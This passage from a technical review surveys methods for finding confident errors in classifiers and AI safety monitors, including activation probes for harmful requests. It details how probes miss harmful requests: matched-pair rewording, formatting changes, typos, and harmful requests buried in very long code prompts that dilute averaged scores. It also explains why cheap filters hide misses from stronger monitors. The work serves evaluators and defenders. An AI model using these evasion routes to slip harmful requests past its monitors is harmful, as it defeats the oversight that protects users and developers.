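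Harmless rewrites could help distinguish these two possibilities. Labellers judged about 250 of the 1,584 test rewrites to be harmless, and these share the odd style of the rest. If the final classifier flags harmless rewrites aimed at earlier classifiers nearly as often as injurious ones, it has mostly learned the style, but if it flags them far less often, it has learned something about injuries.

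In the 2026 evaluation of a layered prompt-injection defence, recall was much higher on synthetic attacks than on original malicious records. This is at most suggestive evidence that the detector had learned how artificial attacks look, because synthetic attacks may simply be easier to detect.

dmz labelled all of these explanations "informed speculation", and Redwood hadn't varied the instructions, the frequency of retraining or the size of the model separately. The one about instructions is the most convincing, because it follows from what the writers had to do and because researchers with other aims found worse misses. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks in which a program can check the answers, partly to find out whether training has to include the worst failures and how often the model needs updating.

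dmz also proposed changing the task so that only vividly described injuries count. A model too weak to understand a hint would then no longer fail by accident. This suits Redwood's interest in future systems that cause harm competently. For someone repairing an injury detector, it would remove most of the writers' misses by redefining them.

### Would step-by-step reasoning have caught it?

In a comment on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported giving the exploding-eyes snippet to GPT-3. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when he asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury. When he told it to work through the text step by step, it went through each sentence and identified the one with the death. He had adjusted the prompt slightly because a more common wording often led to confused reasoning.

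Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a different model's success was unsurprising because the snippet came from an attack on one particular classifier. He thought the important question was how easily someone could find a failure in a given model by attacking it with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed when asked directly, so its success came from the reasoning rather than the change of model.

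Pope's comparison does hold the model fixed, as he says, but Thomas is right that it doesn't measure robustness, because nobody had attacked the version that reasons. A person with the tool might have found other snippets that defeat that version just as quickly. One example also can't show how often reasoning helps.

Pope himself pointed out that Redwood's tool would be hard to use on such a classifier, because the tool needs a score that changes smoothly with the text and a model that reasons ends with yes or no. He suggested sampling n answers and flagging the text if at least k are yes, which gives a threshold of about k/n. Another reader, Sam Marks, proposed training a classifier on the text together with the written reasoning, which would restore a continuous score and its gradients.

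Pope's version would need more than 500 answers for every proposed sentence to match Redwood's threshold of 0.18%, because the lowest threshold that n answers allow is 1/n. An evaluator doesn't need a threshold that low. A reasoning model could read a sample of the texts that the classifier accepts, and people would then check only those in which the model reports an injury.

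## Searching among a classifier's confident predictions

When labeling is expensive, people usually label the inputs on which a classifier has the lowest confidence. Most active learning, a family of methods for choosing training examples, works this way. In an example from Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), a person checks whether a photo shows a cat only when the model's prediction has low confidence.

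A classifier's unknown unknowns are the inputs it gets wrong with high confidence, and they include many of a detector's worst misses. If an injury classifier gives a text a 0.1% chance of describing an injury, it is 99.9% confident that the text doesn't describe one, and active learning will pick that text last. An evaluator who follows the usual advice will therefore find much the same errors as they would by labelling texts near the threshold.

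Low confidence can also be a poor warning of error. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested language models on questions that depend on what a word means in a particular document, without showing them the definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a randomly chosen wrong answer lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its stated confidence were useless. For common words with an unusual meaning, the figure was 46%, presumably because the model used the ordinary meaning and nothing lowered its confidence.

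### Paying people for confident errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), worked with a classifier that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid pages that contain it. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 pages do. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page it missed, and will also find about 1,000 false alarms.

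The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. Workers received one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that fooled the classifier. Trusted judges decided what each page contained.

The researchers needed several attempts to get this right. At first, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed them the classifier's output immediately. But most workers submitted false alarms, which are easier to find because workers only have to look through flagged pages. Some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore split the task in two, one of which accepted only offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless.

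Finally, they made the payment proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. A page misclassified with almost 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one misclassified with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right with low confidence, such as 60%.

For comparison, student interns checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. This is a common way to find more errors, because it includes more uncertain pages than ordinary random sampling does.

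| Share that were errors | Hate speech | Adult content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages submitted by paid workers | 27% | over 25% |
| Pages in the comparison sample | 9% | 16% |

The workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so these percentages leave out every page they looked at and discarded, and don't show that they found errors with less effort. The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, whereas most errors in the comparison sample were close calls.

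Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers' finds were just oddities. They trained a new classifier to tell the misses from the false alarms among them, and it did well on finds it hadn't seen, so the errors had patterns. It did badly on errors from the comparison sample, and a classifier trained on those errors did badly on the workers' finds, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of error. Some of the patterns could come from workers who found one trick and repeated it, as Redwood's writers later did.

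Like Redwood's instructions, the payment rule rewards extreme scores rather than severe content, so a worker earns as much for a barely hateful page as for a vicious one. The researchers assumed that nobody would dispute a page's true label, an assumption that is least safe for these borderline pages.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) gives workers more guidance. Its method learns simple rules that approximate how the classifier makes its confident predictions. A worker then sees one rule and tries to find an exception. For example, if the rule were that pages about gardening are harmless, the worker would look for hate speech on a gardening page.

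### Spending labels where errors appear

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search, so people only have to label the inputs an algorithm picks. The evaluator needs a pool of unlabelled inputs, the classifier's answer and confidence for each, and a fixed number of labels to spend. The evaluator also names a "critical class", an answer that has serious consequences when wrong. For a detector of harmful text, this would be "harmless", so the errors are harmful texts that the detector failed to catch. The search covers every input that the classifier puts in the critical class with more than 65% confidence.

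The algorithm first divides these inputs into groups with short descriptions, such as "contains *baby* and doesn't contain *knife*". It favors groups that differ from one another and whose members have similar content and confidence scores. It repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining inputs relative to a penalty for long descriptions and mixed groups, until every input belongs to a group.

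Choosing which group to label from is then a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group is a machine, and labelling one of its members at random is a play. The reward is

u = (1 if the input is an error, otherwise 0) − γ · cost,

where the cost of a label lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the length of a text, and the researchers set γ to 0.2. The algorithm labels one input from each group and then always picks the group with the highest value of

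ū + √(2 ln N / n),

where ū is the group's average reward so far, n is the number of labels spent on it, and N is the number spent on all groups. The second term is largest for groups with few labels, so the algorithm keeps returning to groups it knows little about. Older rewards also count for less as a group runs out. If 19 inputs remained after a label and 18 remain now, that label has a weight of 18/19 in both ū and the counts.

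Suppose the accepted texts form three groups, with 20 texts in the accident group, and each label costs 1. A miss then scores 0.8 and a harmless text −0.2. Suppose also that the first text the algorithm picks from the accident group is a miss, and every other text it picks is harmless.

| Labels so far | Accidents | Battles | Conversations | Next label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (one per group) | 2.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | Accidents |
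| 4 | 1.47 | 1.46 | 1.46 | Accidents |
| 5 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Battles or conversations |

One miss is enough to bring the algorithm back to accidents twice, and two harmless texts in a row send it elsewhere.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on four datasets, three of text and one of cat and dog images. They deliberately created blind spots, for example by training only on black dogs and non-black cats, or by training on electronics reviews and testing on book reviews. The grouping concentrated the errors. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread across groups, was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. If errors were spread evenly over eight groups, a 35% reduction would be like confining them to about four.

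Compared with always choosing the best group, the bandit algorithm lost the least reward on three of the four datasets and came a close second on the fourth. On the images, it soon stopped choosing white cats, which were in the classifier's training data, and kept choosing white and brown dogs. But the labelling budget was 20% of the pool, which would be 200,000 labels for a service with a million accepted texts.

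The method also depends on descriptions that can pick out the blind spot. If the injuries a classifier misses have no words in common, no group will contain many of them, and Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the search would do no better than chance. When the descriptions do work, the researchers suggest that developers ignore the classifier's answer whenever a new input matches the description of a group with known errors. Shlegeris's no-free-lunch argument predicts this kind of repair.

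### Rewarding errors unlike those already found

The bandit earns the same reward for its fiftieth photo of a white dog as for its first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that this encourages a search to stay in one blind spot. It also gives no credit for finding out how far the blind spot extends, and it treats a freak error like one in a region where many inputs fall. They proposed scoring the whole set of discovered errors S by

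U = Σₓ c(x) · max sim(x, q), taking the maximum over the errors q in S,

where the sum runs over all inputs in the pool, c(x) is the classifier's confidence on x, and sim is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. Each input counts as covered to the extent that it resembles the nearest known error.

Suppose the pool has ten texts about accidents and ten about poisonings, all classified with 90% confidence. Two texts have a similarity of 0.9 if they share a topic and 0.1 if they don't. After one miss about an accident, a second adds only 0.09 to U, because the first already covers the other accident texts, while a miss about a poisoning adds 7.29.

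Finding the best set of inputs to label is intractable, so Bansal and Weld's algorithm greedily labels the input with the highest expected gain. To calculate that gain, it estimates the chance that the classifier is wrong about the input, starting from the classifier's confidence and adjusting for the error rate in the input's cluster. On the same four kinds of data, the algorithm achieved 24–46% more utility than the bandit. It averaged 60.9% of the utility a greedy search would achieve if it were given the location of every error.

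The bandit's lower score is unsurprising, since it wasn't designed to maximise this utility, and the errors each method found are more informative. On cats and dogs, most of the bandit's first five errors were similar tabby cats near a cage, while the new method's first five were much more varied. The varied set is more useful to an evaluator who wants a list of blind spots, but several tabbies near cages are better evidence that one particular blind spot is real.

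### Errors that the confidence already predicts

A classifier that is 70% confident should be wrong 30% of the time. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, pointed out that both earlier methods ignore this. With a threshold of 65%, a search can find plenty of "unknown unknowns" just by labelling inputs at 66%, without learning anything about the classifier's weaknesses. They proposed dividing the number of errors found by the number that the classifier's own confidence implies:

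ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − c), summed over the labelled inputs.

If a search labels 50 predictions made with 70% confidence and finds 15 errors, it has found as many as expected, so the ratio of found to expected errors is 1. At 98% confidence, only one error is expected among 50 predictions, so finding five gives a ratio of 5, even though the search found a third as many errors.

Shlegeris argues that a signal is useful only if it changes the probability of an error given the score, and this ratio measures that change. Suppose a calibrated classifier is wrong on 10% of the inputs it scores at 90%, but all these errors fall within a quarter of the inputs. The error rate in that quarter is 40%, so a search that can identify that quarter gets a ratio of 4, while a search that uses only the confidence score gets 1.

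The ratio is a fair test of whether a search has learned anything, but it can mislead by itself. Fifty texts at 99.9% confidence should contain 0.05 errors on average, so a single miss gives a ratio of 20. An evaluator should therefore also report the number of misses. Errors that occur at the expected rate are still errors, though a stricter threshold would exclude many of those just above 65% confidence.

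Maurer and Bennette also found that labelling the least confident inputs achieved more of Bansal and Weld's utility than their own algorithm did, whereas Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each dataset, so their result is unlikely to be due to chance. The utility formula makes it plausible, because c(x) is the classifier's confidence in the inputs that an error covers, not in the error itself. An easily found error with 66% confidence can therefore add a lot of utility if it resembles many inputs with 95% confidence.

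Their replacement gives each error a reward of ln(1/(1 − c)), where c is the classifier's confidence. The reward is 1.2 at 70% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. It then subtracts the average distance from an input to the nearest known error. On the cats and dogs dataset, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage method and 1.6 times that of the bandit. All the methods did about equally well on two of the text datasets, where the classifier was mostly overconfident just above the threshold.

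### Measuring how easily a prediction changes

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, repeated the criticism with image classifiers whose confidence they had calibrated on separate data. On images of cats and dogs, the bandit and the coverage method had ratios of almost exactly 1, meaning that they found no more errors than one would expect from random images at the same confidence levels.

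The researchers' alternative uses small perturbations, but only to decide which original images to label:

1. For each image, an algorithm looks for the smallest change in the pixels that makes the classifier change its answer. It starts from a heavily altered image with a different answer and moves it gradually back towards the original.
2. The researchers fit a curve that gives the typical size of this change at each level of confidence.
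3. An image's adversarial distance is its own change minus the typical one.
4. People label the images with the lowest distances.

Suppose images classified with 95% confidence typically need an average change of 6 units of brightness per pixel to change the classifier's prediction. An image that needs only 2 has a distance of −4. Its prediction is more fragile than its confidence suggests, so people will label it early. The researchers think this happens when a classifier relies on a superficial pattern while other evidence in the image supports a different label. For example, their classifier labelled a photo of a dog as a cat, apparently because of a light-coloured hand. After a small change to the image, it seemed to rely on the dog's dark nose and gave the right answer.

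On cats and dogs, this search found four times the expected number of errors after 20 labels and more than twice as many as expected after 50. It also had the highest ratio of found to expected errors on the other two datasets, photographs of faces and of footwear. It found fewer errors in total than labelling the images with the least confident predictions did, because it picked images with much more confident predictions. The decline in its ratio suggests that it quickly uses up the most fragile predictions.

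Bennette and colleagues found that every method, including random sampling, selected images that were about equally spread out. This is some evidence against Bansal and Weld's worry that a search will stay in one blind spot. But Bennette and colleagues measured spread using pixels, and two photos that look very different can fool a classifier for the same reason.

It is doubtful whether the method works for text. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) extended it to other data in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* by training a neural network to imitate the classifier and using the imitation's gradients to find small changes. The ratio was about 2 on speech sounds but only about 1 on sentences about films, where other methods did worse. They note that the film classifier was hardly overconfident, so there was little to find. But the original method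 reached a ratio of 4 on the cat and dog classifier, which was also hardly overconfident.

The experiment also represented each sentence by only ten numbers. A small change to those numbers may not correspond to any real sentence, and the researchers expect their imitation technique to do worse on data with more dimensions.

### Language models that describe blind spots

Searches in a fixed pool can't find a kind of error that the pool doesn't contain. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, tried to use known errors to find unseen ones. They collected texts that a classifier got wrong with more than 65% confidence, including texts that automatic attacks had altered by swapping words or characters. Either people or GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then explained what might have caused an error, in a way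 that would also cover similar errors. Whichever gave the explanation then suggested a different possible cause and wrote new labelled texts to fit each explanation.

In one case, an attack had changed "haphazard" to "thoughtless" in a negative film review. GPT-3.5 suggested that such adjectives cause the classifier to make errors and that the word "hypocrite" might too, then wrote a review of a film with a hypocritical hero. The researchers enlarged the training data by 2% with texts generated this way and retrained the classifiers, BERT and Meta's larger open model Llama 2 7B. As a baseline, they instead added the same number of known errors with corrected labels.

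They tested two classifiers on three tasks with two kinds of attack, which makes 12 settings. The published averages appear to give more weight to tasks with more errors, so the last column of the table weights every setting equally.

| Source of the added texts | Reduction in confident errors, published | Reduction, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known errors with corrected labels | about 9% | 8% |
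| People | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.4% | 23.4% |

Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within one percentage point for both people and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's texts cost $46, while those from the 168 human participants cost $1,072. With equal weights, people did almost as well as GPT-3.5, so its advantage is mostly that it is cheaper. People did much better at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a logical inference task, which several participants misunderstood, their texts increased confident errors by 5% in one setting. But one participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had created a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed.

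Lippmann and colleagues counted the errors on test texts altered by the same two kinds of attack. The reductions therefore show that the classifiers became harder to fool with swapped words and characters, but they are weaker evidence about errors on ordinary text. The main comparison also doesn't include a classifier trained on an equal number of GPT-3.5 texts written without any explanation of an error, so some of the benefit may come simply from more varied training data.

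For an evaluator, the explanations may be more useful than the training texts, because each one is a guess about a blind spot. The researchers acknowledge that a lower error count is only indirect evidence that a blind spot is gone, except in a preliminary study where they had created the blind spots themselves. To check a guess directly, an evaluator would need new texts that fit it and similar texts that don't.

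## Probes for harmful requests on rewritten, matched and longer inputs

An evaluator can test a suspected blind spot by changing one property of an input and seeing whether the detector's answer changes. The evaluator can keep the concept and change something else, such as the phrasing or length. A harmful request is still harmful after rewording, so if the detector stops flagging it, the evaluator has found a miss. The evaluator can also remove the concept and keep everything else. If the detector still flags the text, it was relying on something both versions share.

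That second result is a false alarm, but it also helps in finding misses. A probe that flags harmless requests because they are phrased like harmful ones may well miss harmful requests that are phrased differently.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) adds ordinary typos to requests while keeping the concept the same. A language model can mostly still infer what the user wants, but its activation vector at the misspelled token rotates sharply. The rotation fades quickly over the following tokens, so a probe that uses only the last token is probably most vulnerable to typos near the end of a request.

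### Recall on unfamiliar datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. It used the last layer's activation at the last token of the request, and was trained on one public collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on held-back requests from the same collections.

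The researchers then tested the probes on other collections and reported accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points. That range includes two kinds of error. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so every error is a missed harmful request and accuracy is the same as recall. Dolly contains only harmless requests, so every error is a false alarm. The table shows the range across the seven models.

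| Harmful training data | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench | Dolly requests wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

Accuracy dropped by 56 to 99 points on the harmful collections but by only 4 to 21 on Dolly, so most of the loss came from harmful requests that the probes missed.

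A threshold in the wrong place for the new data could explain some of the low recall in the table, but not all of it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. But for six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones. If harmful requests generally scored higher, the probe would flag a larger share of them at any threshold.

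One plausible explanation is grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, the harmless collection used in training, consists mostly of instructions. A probe could separate the two by recognising questions. It would then miss HarmBench's harmful instructions and flag some of Dolly's ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

More varied training data might help. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors of malicious prompts on a dataset left out of training. It reports an AUROC of 0.912 for probes on ordinary activations and 0.838 for probes on SAE features. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The data differ from Wang and colleagues' data, so the results aren't directly comparable, but 0.912 is much higher than one would expect if probes learned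 only the quirks of a dataset.

### Removing the harm and keeping the phrasing

To find out what their probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a weapon became a question about making bread. They then had GPT-4o reword these harmless versions. The table shows how often the probes flagged each version, for three models and requests from AdvBench and HarmBench.

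| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | about 99% | not tested |
| Harmless version | 64–79% | 0–17% |

One caption in the paper reports "high accuracy" on the harmless versions, but the published accuracy is low. The numbers make sense only if "harmless" is the correct label, so the errors are false alarms.

The experiment provides good evidence that phrasing matters, since the probes flagged most of the harmless versions and rewording them removed most of the false alarms. However, it did not test the combination that would have measured misses. The low false-alarm rate on reworded harmless requests is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe that classified every unfamiliar input as harmless would achieve it too. The results on HarmBench suggest that these probes came close to doing that.

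The researchers asked for replacement words that look or sound like the originals, and one of their examples turns laundering money into "lauder clothes". Language models are good at understanding misspelled words, so a model may still have represented some of the "harmless" versions as harmful requests with typos.

Their argument from naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, is weaker. Most of the classifiers they trained reached over 95% accuracy on familiar data. This shows that the datasets are easy to separate by wording, but not that the probes separated them that way, because two methods can reach the same answers from different evidence.

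Changing the probe's layer or the type of classifier didn't help much. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all had low recall on AdvBench (23% to 46%), and logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the harmless versions as the support vector machine. But three of the models could recognise the harm that the probes missed. When the researchers asked whether a request was safe, these models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench.

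Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments don't establish this, because every probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, with at most 500 requests from each. When two collections differ in both style and harmfulness, a probe can fit the labels using either difference. The direct questions also changed the model's input. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, append such a question to the input and place a probe on its last token, so that the probe can use activations from when the model is already computing the answer.

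### Matched pairs on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tests a harder distinction, using 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and have a similar form. For example, one request might ask for help spreading a malicious program, and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

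His main probe is very simple. It takes the average activation vector for 100 harmful AdvBench requests, subtracts the average for 100 harmless Alpaca requests, and scales the result to length 1. If v is this direction, the score of a request x is

s(x) = v · z(x),

where z(x) contains, for each entry of the activation vector, its highest value over the first 64 tokens. Schwarz set the threshold so that the probe caught about 95% of another 100 harmful AdvBench requests. He then applied it unchanged to the matched pairs, for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

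On other AdvBench requests and XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words, AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999. On the main set of 70 pairs, it dropped to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probe still scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, but ordering pairs correctly doesn't guarantee that one threshold can separate all harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 7, while a harmful request about picking locks scores 6 and its harmless partner scores 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to flag the harmful lock-picking request also flags the harmless malware request.

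Schwarz also trained three other classifiers on the same activations and set their thresholds the same way. The next table gives one range for his main probe across the five models and another for the other classifiers across all 15 classifier-model combinations.

| Probe | AdvBench requests caught | Matched harmful requests caught | Matched harmless requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages | 94–98% | 94–100% | 69–99% |
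| Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers | 92–97% | 20–67% | 0–21% |

The main probe missed almost nothing, but only because it flagged nearly everything on a dangerous topic. The other probes missed 33% to 80% of the harmful requests. An evaluator who had tested those probes only on AdvBench would have expected them to miss at most 8%.

Logistic regression ranked the matched requests better than the main probe did for every model. It missed more harmful requests because its threshold, set on AdvBench, was too high for the new requests. This is partly a calibration problem, which is easier to fix than an inability to tell the requests apart. But when Schwarz chose new thresholds for the main probe using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of its miss rate and false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%.

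In a smaller experiment on one model, he changed the requests' formatting in two ways while keeping their meaning. He considered 135 pairs in which the probe had originally flagged the harmful request and the model could pick it out both before and after the change. One change pushed 50 of these harmful requests below the probe's threshold, and the other pushed 45. Both changes also made every request longer than the probe's limit of 64 tokens, so the probe may have missed some of them because it no longer processed the whole text.

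### What the two studies disagree about

Both studies used the harmless requests in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Schwarz's main probe flagged at most 1.2%, and his other classifiers flagged none. On an independent set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42%. These studies use different models, layers, training data and thresholds, so it's unclear what caused the gap, but not all probes are sensitive to alarming words. A probe with a low false-alarm rate on XSTest can still flag many harmless requests elsewhere, as Schwarz's main probe did with most of the harmless requests in his pairs.

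The studies also differ on whether activations provide information that the wording doesn't. Schwarz trained two classifiers only on word and character patterns. They did nearly as well as the probes on AdvBench and XSTest, which fits Wang and colleagues' result. On the matched pairs, however, their AUROC was only 0.535 to 0.567, while the probes scored at least 0.701, so the probes must have used something beyond the patterns these classifiers could detect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. Its probes clearly beat word matching on prompts written to make word matching fail, but lost much of that advantage on the independent set.

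When Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three models he tried. Classifiers trained on his main set also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contained information that separates the requests, but the probe had not learned to use it from the original training data. This is evidence against the claim that probes inherently rely on superficial patterns.

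These results do not show that the repaired probes detect harmful intent, though. A classifier using simple word patterns, trained on matched pairs in the same way, reached 0.955. The pairs must therefore still differ in wording, and a probe could have learned those differences instead. No second person checked Schwarz's labels. An automated judge agreed with them for 94% of individual requests but rated only 72% of pairs as similar in form.

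A more independent attempt at repair used 4,082 other requests in 43 categories. One of its methods subtracts averages as before, but gives less weight to directions in which requests vary a lot for unrelated reasons. With thresholds set on these other requests, this method and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. That is a big improvement, but they caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful requests in the other three sets of pairs, so a threshold that works well on one set of matched pairs can miss many harmful requests in another.

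Some errors may be impossible to fix from the text alone. Whether help with a malicious program is harmful can depend on the user's role and authorisation, which neither a probe nor a judge who sees only the same text can verify. Schwarz therefore labels the action requested rather than the user's true intent.

### Short attacks inside very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested a different change, from short inputs to very long ones. They inserted requests for help with cyberattacks at the start of a large body of computer code, at its end, or just before its last part. The harmless long prompts, built in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe missed 14% of harmful requests in the short inputs and 99% in the long ones. The harmful requests differed from those in the short test set, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled,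 but the increase in misses is far too large for that difference to explain.

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, every token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the average is above 0. The request alone averages 4. With 200 tokens of code, the average is exactly 0, so even a short program is enough to hide it. With 900,000 tokens of code, it is

(50 × 4 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,050 ≈ −0.9997,

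compared with −1 for the code alone. Lowering the threshold won't help, because real programs differ from each other by much more than 0.0003.

An attention probe also averages over tokens, but it learns to give some tokens more weight. Even if each token of the harmful request gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request has only about 5% of the total weight in the long prompt.

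MultiMax, the design Kramár and colleagues introduced, doesn't average at all. A small neural network first turns the activation at each token j into a vector yⱼ. Several "heads", each with its own learned vector vₕ, then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

In the example above, a single head would give the harmful request a score of 4 however much code surrounded it. But any token can trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.01% for a prompt of 100 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

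As a compromise, the team selected a probe for further experiments that computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. This reduces the effect of a single odd token. An earlier solution from Cunningham and colleagues uses the highest value of a moving average in which each new token has a weight of one half. Four harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 1, raise that average from 0 to 0.94.

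| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Attention within windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

All but the last of these probes were trained only on short conversations. Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations don't fit in memory. MultiMax and the selected probe may differ by only a handful of misses on long attacks, since only 436 were left after the team removed those that overlapped with the training data. The two differ more clearly in their false alarms. A variant of MultiMax with more heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

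Changing how the probe combines its token scores thus almost eliminated a blind spot without any new training examples of it, whereas Schwarz's repair needed new labels. But the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation, down from 63% for the linear probe, and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as narratives, down from 48%.

### Misses that the stronger classifier never sees

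Because probes add so little cost, developers can use one as a filter in front of a more expensive classifier. In the arrangement that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the filter treats every input below a threshold as harmless and sends the rest to a large language model for a decision. If a fraction f of harmless inputs gets through the filter, the cost per harmless input is

cost of the filter + f × cost of the large model.

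If the filter uses 0.1% as much compute as the large model and sends it 5% of inputs, the two together use 5.1% of the compute needed to check everything with the large model. In tests on requests about biological weapons, the best filters reduced compute by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss of performance.

Recall multiplies in the same way:

overall recall = share of harmful inputs that the filter sends on × large model's recall on those inputs.

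The large model can correct the filter's false alarms, but it never receives the attacks the filter misses, so overall recall can't exceed the filter's. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 94% of the long attacks by itself. If their averaging probe had filtered its inputs, using the threshold from the table, Flash would have received fewer than 1% of those attacks. No threshold would help much here, even the lower one a developer would normally choose for a filter, because long prompts get almost the same average with or without an attack.

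Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe classifies inputs that score below the lower one as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and a language model classifies the rest. This combination had a lower miss rate than the language model alone, with less than 10% of inputs going to the language model. It corrects the probe's errors between the thresholds but not its unknown unknowns, because inputs that the probe misclassifies with high confidence never reach the language model.

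A filter can perform well on average and still reliably miss certain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that using the filter and the large model together sometimes worked slightly better than using the large model alone. They think this is because the two make different mistakes, so the filter removes more of the large model's false alarms than of its correct detections. They warn that this advantage may disappear if attackers can find inputs that reliably get past the filter. None of the attackers in their data had targeted these detectors.

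An evaluator learns little about the filter's misses from the inputs that reach the large model. A better approach is to take a random sample of the inputs the filter discarded, have the large model check each one once, and have people read the ones it flags. The sample should include enough long prompts, since these may be a small share of the traffic but contain most of the misses. This approach would still not find harmful inputs that both the filter and the large model miss.

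## A language model searching for the misses of a high-stakes probe

A controlled rewrite tests a guess that the evaluator already has, for example that length matters. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, had a language model make the guesses instead. The model wrote conversations, received feedback on which ones a probe got wrong, and used that feedback to write more.

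### The probe and its test results

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built the probe to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a language model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. Medical and investment advice are typical examples. It uses the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. If xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, the probe computes

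score = σ( Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ) ),

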